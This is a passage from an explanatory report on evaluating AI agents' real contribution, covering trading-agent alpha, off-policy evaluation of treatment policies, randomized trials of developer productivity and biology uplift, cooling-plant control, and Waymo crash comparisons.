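In another example, an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps. When Li and colleagues compare the agent with random action, nearly every step gets a similar share of the credit, because a mistake at any point could have spoiled the run. When they compare it with a simple program that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, since the program would have taken them anyway. The credit goes instead to picking up the key, unlocking the door and the moves in the first room that the program would have got wrong.

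### What a rerun can't restore

The support company can't take back a real refund for each rerun, so *Causal Agent Replay* uses mock tools in its demonstrations. According to Chen and colleagues, a restart is valid only if everything that affects what happens next is either in the record or can be drawn again by the evaluator from the right probabilities. A simulated customer can meet that condition, but a real customer has moods and plans that no log contains. Any estimate from a simulation is limited by how realistic the simulated customer is.

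When a model runs on a provider's servers, the provider may update it between the failure and the investigation. The reruns would then test a different policy from the one that failed. *Causal Agent Replay* reports how often a replayed model repeats its recorded actions, which would at least reveal a large change.

Success on artificial cases is also weak evidence of how well a method will work on real failures. *Causal Agent Replay* was checked against simulated episodes with three steps and a known cause. Deng and colleagues also tested models on Who&When Pro, a newer set of episodes into which researchers had inserted errors. When given the whole transcript at once, the models found 68% to 72% of the faulty steps in Who&When Pro, but only 15% to 18% in the original Who&When. Inserted errors may be easier to spot, or their labels may be more reliable because the researchers know where they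 put them.

Most of these tools start from a failure, though the same calculations work for a success. An evaluator could restart a ticket that closed and count how often it closes again. But redrawing the agent's actions misses consistent skill, just as it misses consistent faults, even if the ticket would have stayed open without the agent. To find out what the agent added, the evaluator has to restart the ticket without the agent, which requires knowing what the staff and the customer would have done.

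## Agents judged on past markets and past patients

Nobody can rerun the 2022 stock market with a different investor, or repeat a patient's stay in intensive care with a different drug. Developers therefore test trading agents and treatment systems on old records. An agent can look better than it is on both kinds of record, because share prices tend to rise over the years and many patients recover, whoever makes the decisions.

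A price history includes the prices of shares that the agent did not buy. If the agent trades too little to move prices, an evaluator can work out what any other portfolio would have earned on the same days. A patient's record, however, contains the result of only one course of treatment, so the evaluator has to estimate what any other treatment would have done.

### Holding the market

The simplest reference for a trading agent is buy-and-hold, which means buying a set of shares on the first day and keeping them until the last. It is the natural reference for someone who, without the agent, would put the money in an index fund that holds the whole market. But an agent that keeps half its money in cash will usually trail buy-and-hold when prices rise and beat it when they fall, even if the agent has no trading skill.

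Investors therefore split a return into two parts. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, and part of the return simply comes from that exposure. Alpha is the part that exposure does not explain. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, estimate both with a standard regression:

R − R_f = α + β(R_m − R_f) + ε

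R is the agent's return, R_m is the market's, R_f is the return on a safe asset such as Treasury bills, and ε is noise. The regression finds the α and β that best fit the whole series of returns.

A hypothetical agent that always keeps half its money in an index fund and half in Treasury bills paying 4% a year has a beta of 0.5.

| | Rising year | Falling year |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | +20% | −20% |
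| Agent | +12% | −8% |
| Agent minus buy-and-hold | −8 points | +12 points |
| Return expected from exposure | 4 + 0.5 × (20 − 4) = 12% | 4 + 0.5 × (−20 − 4) = −8% |
| Alpha | 0 | 0 |

Alpha is the agent's contribution relative to a portfolio with the same exposure. The exposure may still be worth having, for instance to an owner who would otherwise have left the money in a bank account, but that owner could have got it from an index fund.

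### Ninety-one runs without measurable skill

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six language models trade the shares of 56 large American companies in three recorded periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of 2026. The models ranged from a very small open one to mid-size commercial ones. Every fifth trading day, each model received prices, indicators and headlines and replied with its orders, which went through at the next day's opening prices, with realistic costs.

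Wang's regression controlled for exposure to the market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. The results for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, show how misleading a comparison with buy-and-hold can be. They are averages over six runs per period, with names and dates hidden.

| Period | Index fund | GPT-5.6 Luna | Difference | Alpha (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, rising | +12.1% | +7.8% | −4.3 points | +3.5% |
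| 2022, falling | −18.6% | −3.7% | +14.9 points | −3.0% |
| 2020, crash and rebound | +17.2% | +0.9% | −16.3 points | −8.4% |

The agent did best relative to the fund in 2022 because it held few shares, but that year it earned slightly less than its exposures would have predicted. In 2026 it trailed the fund but had a positive alpha.

None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. That alone is weak evidence against skill, because a single run's alpha has a standard error of about 7.2% a year. An agent would have had to earn roughly 14% a year beyond its exposures to reach significance. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the agents probably had little or no skill on average. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return, with gains and losses both counted by absolute size.

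A year's return is a single number, but the runs contained 9,101 decisions to buy or sell. Wang compared each one with the same decision applied to random shares from the same sector on the same day. An agent with no skill would average the 50th percentile, and these runs averaged the 54th. Chance would often produce a gap that small even if the 91 runs had been independent. The agents' selling looked worse than their buying. Over the five trading days after a sale, the shares they had sold beat the index fund by an average of 0.32%.

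The agents also timed the 2020 crash badly. They had 69% of their money in shares at the peak, 14% at the bottom and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. A textbook rule that follows price trends made 67.4% in that period and 19.0% in 2026, more than any of the agents.

The return of one run is weak evidence of which model is better. Two runs of the same model in the same period with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the average returns of the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart. Reruns with the same seed, on slightly revised code, still differed by 5.4 points.

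Wang also took the headlines away from two of the models. Their returns changed by −0.3 points on average, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7, so the test could have missed a benefit of a few points. Giving them headlines about the wrong company made no measurable difference either. All five models that traded regularly preferred shares with favourable headlines, but favourable headlines had almost no correlation with the next week's returns.

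### Tomorrow's news and remembered prices

A replay of history can give an agent information that no investor had at the time. Many companies publish their results after the market closes. If the evaluator matches news to prices by date alone, the agent can read the evening's headline and trade at that afternoon's price.

Wang measured how much timing matters using a simple rule that buys a share after good company results or forecasts and bets against it after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when news was matched by date, but lost 0.067% per trade when each headline appeared only after its publication time and the trade went through at the next opening price. An evaluator who matched news by date would have credited the rule with skill it did not have.

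The model may also remember what happened. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how particular shares had moved in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for a period after its training data ended. This memory did not produce better trading. Runs with real names earned 1.3 points more than runs with hidden names, but they also held more shares, with a beta 0.21 higher on average.

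Names can affect decisions even when they don't improve results. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a model whose only market data were prices and figures calculated from them. When it could see the real stock codes, it recommended buying more of one Chinese share, calling it a defensive blue chip, though nothing in the data described the company. When the researchers replaced the codes with aliases and kept the same numbers, the model declined to trade in all 25 trials.

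They then tested ten leading models on large Chinese companies from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden. Most of the agents' returns came from exposure to the market and to particular styles of share. Nine of the ten had a negative alpha from choosing shares, and the other's was close to zero. This agrees with Wang's result, which came from a different country and mostly different models.

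### Why some agents beat buy-and-hold

Other tests have been kinder to the agents. StockBench, a benchmark by Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *STOCKBENCH*, covers 82 trading days from March to June 2025 and 20 well-known American shares. Buy-and-hold earned 0.4%, and 8 of the 13 models earned more, up to 2.5%. All 13 also had a smaller maximum loss from a peak. (The paper's summary nevertheless describes most models as struggling to beat buy-and-hold, which does not fit its own results.)

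Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with FINSABER, a test that covers 2004 to 2024. They first reran two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on an earlier evaluation that covered six months and four famous companies. FinMem's developers had reported a gain of 61.8% on Tesla, while buy-and-hold lost 20.5%. In the reruns, FinMem gained 19.9% with one model and 5.3% with another. Both results were still well ahead of buy-and-hold, but FinMem did not consistently lead on the other three companies.

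The advantage disappeared in the longer test. Li and colleagues drew shares from the lists of large companies as they stood at the time, including companies that later left the stock exchange. On randomly chosen shares, buy-and-hold earned 6.7% a year, FinAgent 4.5% and FinMem −0.1%. The paper reports alphas for two other selections, and neither agent's was significant in either. FinAgent did earn more than buy-and-hold on shares that had recently risen (14.0% against 9.9% a year), but its estimated alpha of 6.6% was so noisy that an agent with no skill could easily have produced it.

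Several differences could explain the disagreement:

- *Noise.* StockBench's best model beat buy-and-hold by 2.1 points. If its agents' returns were as noisy as those in Wang's study, the standard error over 82 days would be about 4 points (7.2 × √(82/252), with 252 trading days in a year). Chen and colleagues ran every model three times, which averages out the model's own randomness but not the luck of those particular 82 days.
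- *Exposure.* StockBench does not report alpha, so the agents may simply have held a different amount of risk. Their smaller losses from a peak suggest caution. In separate tests, however, all of them trailed buy-and-hold in a falling market and beat it in a rising one, which is what a bolder portfolio would do. Only a regression could settle this.
- *Choice of shares.* One model, Kimi-K2, lost 4.6% when it could choose from 5 shares, gained 3.2% with 10 and lost 0.5% with 30. Lists of today's successful companies cause a further problem, known as survivorship bias. An equal holding of Wang's 56 companies gained 40.1% in the 2020 period, against 17.2% for the index fund, largely because the list contains companies that went on to stay large.
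- *Costs.* StockBench charges nothing for trading, although its agents can trade every day.
- *Models.* FINSABER's agents ran on older models than StockBench's, so some of the difference could be real progress. Wang's negative result with newer models makes this less likely to be the main reason.

Noise and unmeasured exposure are enough to explain why the studies' results differ, because an agent can beat buy-and-hold by 2 points over four months and have no alpha. The evidence suggests that agents lack skill in choosing shares, at least when they are general-purpose models that trade large companies on public prices and news. Wang's agents made one model call per decision, without tools or private data, so the result may not apply to agents that have either.

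### Treatments that the doctors did not give

A system that recommends treatments is a policy in the sense used throughout this report. Testing a new policy on patients straight away could be dangerous, so researchers use off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients whose doctors followed their own policies to estimate how patients would have fared under the new one.

One method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the new policy. In an invented example, 100 patients are in similar condition. Doctors give drug A to 90 of them, and 72 survive. They give drug B to the other 10, and 9 survive. The new policy would give everyone drug B.

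1. For each patient, divide the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment given by the probability that the doctors would. For drug B that is 1/0.1 = 10. For drug A it is 0/0.9 = 0.
2. Multiply each outcome by this weight, counting survival as 1 and death as 0.
3. Average over all 100 patients: (9 × 10)/100 = 90%.

The estimate is based on only ten patients. One more death among them would have lowered it to 80%, the survival rate on drug A.

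Long treatments make this far worse, because the weights for successive decisions multiply. A patient treated for three days, with a decision every four hours, has 18 decisions. If the doctors agreed with the new policy half the time at each one, only about one patient in 262,000 would have received the policy's treatment throughout. Researchers report the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate.

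Fitted Q evaluation does not use the weights. It trains a model to predict the final outcome of each action if the new policy makes all later decisions, which is the quantity Q(s, a) from the corrections for luck. The evaluator then averages the predictions over the patients. This gives steadier estimates, but the model has little data to predict from where doctors rarely chose an action. A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's predictions and uses the weights to correct their errors.

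All three methods need the records to contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. If doctors kept drug B for patients who looked stronger and nobody wrote that down, the calculation will count the effect of the patients' strength as an effect of drug B. The support company's dispatcher caused the same problem by sending the easy tickets to the agent.

### Random doses that beat the doctors

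In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) examined how well such estimates worked for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a policy chose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. They compared ten policies on nine measures, in 13 groups of patients and with three definitions of a good outcome. They repeated each comparison with five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations.

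Some of the policies were deliberately foolish. These are a few of the estimates for the full test group under one definition of a good outcome. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs for anyone | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Highest doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Trained policy (DQN) | −3.79 | −0.14 |
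| Trained policy (CQL) | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Trained policy (IQL) | −5.83 | −0.51 |

The doctors' recorded result was −4.39. Importance sampling scored random doses above the doctors and above three of the four trained policies in the study. The doubly robust method scored every policy in the table above the doctors and ranked giving everyone the highest doses among the best.

Whenever a foolish policy, such as picking doses at random, scored better than the doctors, Luo and colleagues took it as a sign that the estimate was unreliable. An ordinary benchmark runs the random policy and uses its score as the minimum that other policies should beat. Nobody runs that policy on the patients in medical records, so its score has to be estimated, and an implausibly good one suggests a problem with the scoring method.

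Which trained policy did best also depended on the definition of a good outcome. DQN won most often under one definition and CQL under another. Under the third, a simple model that imitated doctors won more often than any of the trained policies.

### A gain that came from how ill patients were

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, August 2026) shows how a more careful evaluation can still mislead. The study used the records of 44,894 stroke patients in a Korean registry. The trained policy chose among six combinations of treatments meant to prevent another stroke, such as blood thinners and statins. Its reward was based mainly on disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

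Importance sampling was too unreliable to use because its effective sample size was 0.21%, or about 94 patients if that share held for the whole group. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q evaluation and estimated that the policy outperformed the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for patients who got worse in the first three days raised the estimated gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

Patients who arrive more seriously ill tend to end up more disabled, and they get different treatment. A model that does not properly separate the effects of severity and treatment may credit a treatment with the good results of patients who were never very ill. Rhee trained a second model to predict each patient's disability from information recorded before treatment. This model's predictions explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. Rhee then subtracted the prediction from the outcome, so that the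 reward measured whether patients did better or worse than expected.

In principle, this subtraction cannot change a policy's true gain. If f is the predicted outcome, which depends only on the patient's condition on arrival, then

[V(policy) − E(f)] − [V(doctors) − E(f)] = V(policy) − V(doctors).

Both policies face the same patients, so E(f) cancels. If the estimated gain changes, either the estimates contain errors or something else in the comparison has also changed.

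| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability after three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability compared with prediction | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early worsening, both compared with predictions | +0.0025 | 0.291 |

Some of the fall from 0.0069 to 0.0033 may come from removing an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a nearly full recovery, which were in Rhee's first reward but not in the adjusted one. The results after one year, for 35,744 patients, are more convincing because neither version of the final reward had these extras. In those results, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

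The correction may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's more cautious estimate, but the policy's gain was small even before the correction. Doctors usually regard one point on the disability scale, or 0.167 in these units, as the smallest difference that matters to patients. The original gain was 0.0069, or 4% of that.

A common check did not detect the problem. Researchers often calculate how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to influence both treatment and outcome to explain a result away, and by this test the gain of 0.0101 looked very secure. But the test applies only to unrecorded factors. Here the records included how ill the patients were, and that information had entered the estimate through the reward.

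The policy may also have had little room to improve care, because the hospitals were specialist centres that mostly followed the guidelines. More than 80% of patients with an irregular heartbeat already received the recommended blood thinners. A similar system might do more where care is less consistent.

### A language model that chooses doses

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate doctors' doses in sepsis (*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*). The model proposes several doses, and a separate program trained on patients' outcomes picks one. Unlike free-text recommendations, the system's choices can be assessed with off-policy evaluation, because the probability of each of the 25 possible choices can be calculated exactly.

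The doubly robust estimate put the system 0.214 above the doctors on patients not used in training, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The system also scored higher than the doctors under fitted Q evaluation. Its proposed doses resemble the doctors' choices, but Pei and colleagues acknowledge that this resemblance does not guarantee that the records cover every dose the system picks.

The agreement between the two methods is only partly reassuring. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that such estimators share assumptions, so they can agree and all be wrong. For example, if doctors based decisions on information missing from the records, both estimates could be too high.

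### Checks that both fields can use

Wang subtracts exposure and Rhee subtracts predicted disability, in both cases to remove a part of the outcome that the agent's skill did not produce. But exposure is the agent's choice, unlike how ill a patient is on arrival, which nobody chooses. An owner may reasonably care about exposure, so an evaluator should report it next to alpha.

A random reference is more informative if it matches the agent in everything except the skill under test. Wang's random trades kept the day, sector and direction of each real trade. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) similarly assigns patients treatments at random, in the proportions that doctors used. A policy that beats this reference has done more than choose a good overall mix of treatments. The same framework also tests a policy of giving every patient the same treatment. If that policy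 does best, the hospital may need only a simple rule.

Evaluators in both fields also have to keep out information that reveals the answer. Wang's software replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen date with random ones and checks that everything the agent saw up to that date stays identical. In the sepsis records, Luo and colleagues found that the measurements of a patient's condition included the amount of fluid given in the same four hours. They removed it because it was part of the action the policy was supposed to choose.

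The checks themselves need testing. Wang planted 48 leaks of future information in recorded runs. The original check missed 12 of them because the chosen dates rarely fell on days when the agent made a decision. When Wang moved the dates to decision days, the check caught all 48. Rhee similarly tested the correction by estimating how much real benefit it would remove.

Policies that stay close to ordinary practice are easier to evaluate. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes building them from the treatments that doctors most often give to similar patients, so that the records contain many relevant cases. By contrast, in one of its comparisons, the estimated value of a random policy was 1.7, with an interval from −4.8 to 5.1, which is too wide to be useful. But a policy close to ordinary practice usually has less to add to it. Similarly, a trading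 agent that holds nearly the whole market has an alpha that is easy to measure precisely but probably small.

### From records to real decisions

Testing an agent on past prices gives good evidence of how much it earned beyond the return from its exposures, if the test covers enough markets and keeps out future information. It gives weaker evidence about next year, because other investors may have adopted the same idea by then. Live trading prevents leaks of future information, but nobody can later run a new model through the same test, because those trading days have passed.

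Patient records support weaker conclusions. Researchers can use them to rule out policies that doctors' practice gives no basis for judging, and to get ideas about which patients a trial should include. In Rhee's data, for example, the choice of treatment seemed to matter more after severe strokes, but Rhee offers this only as a hypothesis for a trial. Records also don't show what happens when doctors ignore a recommendation, misread it or rely on it too much. Zhao therefore recommends moving in stages from records to other hospitals, then to silent use, where nobody sees the system's recommendations, and then to limited use by doctors and a controlled study.

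## Comparing people and systems with and without an AI agent

Controlled studies involve less guesswork than studies of old records. If a coin toss decides which patients' doctors see an agent's recommendations, the evaluator can estimate the effect of those recommendations without knowing why doctors choose one drug over another or what makes patients recover.

### What the coin toss does

Suppose the support company tosses a coin for every ticket. Let Z be 1 if the toss sends the ticket to the agent and 0 if it leaves the ticket to the ordinary routine. As before, Y1 and Y0 are the ticket's outcomes with and without the agent, and Y is the one the company sees. The toss makes the two groups alike on average, so

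E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[Y1] − E[Y0].

The company can observe everything on the left side of the equation, and the right side is the agent's average contribution. The equation doesn't require a model of how customers behave or how staff work. If each group had 500 tickets, and the closure rates were 75% with the agent and 60% without it, the estimate would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 21.

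The equation assumes that sending one ticket to the agent doesn't affect the others, but in a real queue it might. If the agent takes half the tickets, staff have more time for the rest and may close 68% of them instead of 60%. The trial would then show a contribution of 7 percentage points, although giving the agent the whole queue would still raise closures from 60% to 75%. This effect of one group on the other is called spillover. The company could avoid it by switching the agent on for the whole queue in some weeks and off in others, but then one week's backlog would carry over into the next.

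Evaluators usually assign people or tasks at random to groups with and without the agent if the groups can work separately. If there is only one system to test, such as a building's cooling plant, they usually switch the agent on and off.

### Developers who thought they were faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The programmers had worked on their project for five years on average. The researchers assigned each task to be done either with or without access to AI tools.

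Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the results apply to the AI tools in use from February to June 2025.

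Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can raise both without getting more work done, by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this by fixing the tasks in advance and measuring time:

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1.

A value of −50% would mean that tasks took half as long with AI. The developers' forecasts also helped reduce noise, because they showed which tasks were likely to be long regardless of the coin toss.

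Allowing AI made the work take 19% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

If a task took 119 minutes with AI and a developer believed AI had cut the time by 20%, that implies the task would have taken about 149 minutes without AI (119/0.8). The trial's estimate is 100 minutes. The developers had recorded how long their tasks took, so most of the error was presumably in their estimates of how long the same tasks would have taken without AI.

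The trial measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, which is what an employer buying the tools would want to know. The developers could always choose not to use AI, so anyone who correctly judged when it would save time should not have been slower on average.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the result and found evidence that five contributed. They could not entirely rule out that the experiment itself had affected the result. They also warned against applying the result to other settings, since the participants were experts working on mature code they knew well. A newcomer to a project has more to gain from a tool that can explain the code.

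### Finding people who will work without AI

METR, the research organization that ran the first trial, began another in August 2025 (METR, 2026). By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The new trial included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | AI tools | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
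|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

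Even when a trial assigns tasks fairly at random to be done with or without AI, it can only estimate the effect on the tasks that people submit. Holding tasks back can change the result a lot. In an invented example, a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, so it saves 23% overall. If the developer keeps half of the 40 out of the trial, the average saving on the remaining 80 tasks is about 16%. If the developer keeps out all 40, it is 5%.

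Some developers also failed to finish tasks that the toss had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Holding tasks back before the toss changes which tasks the result applies to, but dropping them afterward makes the two groups of tasks no longer alike. If the abandoned tasks would have been slow, work without AI looks faster than it was. Time was also hard to record because developers often did something else while an agent was working.

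Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its later trial very weak evidence of how much. The first trial is a good reason not to rely on what developers say about their own speed.

METR is considering shorter experiments, higher pay, and tasks chosen by the researchers. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and differences between them would make the estimate noisier.

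### Danger beyond what the internet supplies

A trial can also measure marginal risk, which here means the danger that a model adds to what the internet already supplies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks chosen for their relevance to biological misuse. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. They counted people who dropped out as failures, which kept the two groups as randomly assigned.

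Four of the people with the models (5.2%) and five of those without them (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks. This does not prove that the models added nothing.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so the ratio of the two success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, and the trial could not rule out that the models doubled the chance of success. A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The mid-2025 models therefore probably helped a little, and a very large effect is unlikely.

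A test on a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models had an accuracy of more than 17%, compared with about 5% for those with internet access alone. The two studies differ in more than the kind of task, so they don't show exactly how much of that help is lost in a laboratory. But a regulator who had only the computer test results could easily overestimate what novices could do in practice.

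Marginal risk also depends on whether the reference includes earlier models. Suppose each new model raises the chance of success by 10% relative to its predecessor. After seven releases the chance has nearly doubled (1.1⁷ = 1.95), but each comparison with the previous model shows an increase of only 10%. A fixed internet-only reference would show the total increase, but it is becoming harder to maintain because ordinary search engines now use AI. Becker and colleagues already had this problem, and allowed search engines in their no-AI condition.

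### Taking turns to cool a building

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), researchers at DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane used the on-off design. Their agent ran one cooling plant at a university campus and another at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes it could adjust temperatures and water flows or turn equipment on and off. The researchers compared it with each plant's existing controller, a set of rules written by engineers. The agent and the existing controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site.

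Alternating the two controllers daily exposes both to similar weather. It also balances out the weekly routine, because a week has an odd number of days and each controller therefore runs on every day of the week once every two weeks. Choosing the controller by coin toss each day would protect better against patterns nobody anticipated.

The main danger is that one controller's day affects the next controller's results. In an invented example, two controllers are equally efficient, and either would use 100 units of energy a day if it always ran the building. One of them leaves the building slightly warm every evening, which saves it 5 units and makes the other controller use 5 more the next morning. The meters show 95 units against 105, so the first controller wrongly appears to use almost 10% less energy. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after every change of controller, which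 removes this error only if the building settles within two hours.

They also compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Matching on demand is riskier than matching on temperature, because the controller might affect how much cooling a building needs. In these comparisons, the agent used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed building, while keeping to the comfort limits about as well as the existing controller did.

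Engineers had tuned the existing controller before the trial, so the agent was compared with a better controller than most buildings have. Luo and colleagues reasonably expect that the agent would save more compared with an average plant. But if tuning alone saves 5% and the agent then saves 9% of what is left, the total saving is 13.6% (1 − 0.95 × 0.91), and part of that comes from the engineers' tuning, which an owner could have without the agent.

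The researchers also retrained the agent every day on the latest data, so it changed during the trial. At one site, the savings grew over time. More data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather may have caused this, but the researchers could not separate their effects because all three came over the same months. The agent saved less on hot days, when the equipment was near its limits and the agent had few choices left. Both trials took place between the warm and cold seasons, so the savings over a full year could be different.

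*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still uses these trials as its example of reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, and describes them as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### Eighty-two percent fewer injury crashes

Some well-known comparisons don't use random assignment. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, calculates that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers.

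Waymo builds the human reference in four steps:

1. Take police crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where its cars operate.
2. Keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leaving out freeways.
3. Give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.
4. Raise the rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police.

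The last step relies on a national estimate that may not fit these cities. But without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%.

The reference also explains most of the variation between cities.

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human reference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
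| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |

Waymo's injury crash rate is lower in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but the reduction relative to human drivers is smaller in Phoenix because human drivers there have far fewer injury crashes.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even minor scrapes in those years, which human drivers rarely do, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury result is close to that of the other comparison, which is reassuring, though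 both rely on crash reports that Waymo files. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, even though Waymo's own figures show the largest reduction in injury crashes there. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different outcomes and the IIHS figure covers an earlier period, but they show that how much safer the cars appear depends on which crashes are counted.

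Driverless cars also carry fewer people who could be injured. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at reported crashes of driverless cars from several companies and found that 52% of the cars were empty. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, someone was hurt in 28%, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. When Jang counted only cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%.

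Jang measured how often a crash causes an injury, not how often cars crash, so this does not remove 42% of Waymo's 82% reduction. As a rough check, if Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion as Jang's figure (44/28), it would be about 1.05, and the reduction would be 72%. Empty cars spare people from injury, but that is not evidence of skilful driving. Airbag deployments are a better indication of skill, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off.

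Other signs of a serious crash, such as towing, can mislead. In Jang's full set of records, tow trucks removed the automated car alone in 791 crashes, but removed the other vehicle in just 159. The companies tow an automated car whenever it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

Jang also used a method that doesn't need mileage figures. Every rear-end crash has one vehicle that strikes and one that is struck. If the number of times a car is struck reflects how much it is on the road, dividing the number of times it strikes another vehicle by the number of times it is struck measures how it is driven. This ratio averages 1 for human drivers and was 0.12 for the driverless cars. The method would make a car look safer than it is if the car brakes abruptly and so gets hit more often. Jang found no sign of this in the rear-end crashes, but the records aren't sufficient to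 rule it out.

The human reference includes drunk drivers and old cars. That suits a comparison with the traffic around Waymo's cars, but a passenger might otherwise have taken a taxi. Waymo says there are no public data on taxi and ride-hailing crashes that cover a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's cars with Uber and other ride-hailing cars in San Francisco, but Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles there at the time. Limiting the comparison to newer cars made little difference in a study of insurance claims that Waymo cites. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models.

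Gizmodo also points out that about a quarter of human driving is on highways and freeways, where Waymo's cars had driven little before November 2025. This doesn't bias the 82% figure, because the human reference leaves out freeways, but the figure doesn't cover freeway driving. Gizmodo adds that there is little public information about how often human staff help the cars remotely. Any credit therefore belongs to the whole system, including those staff.

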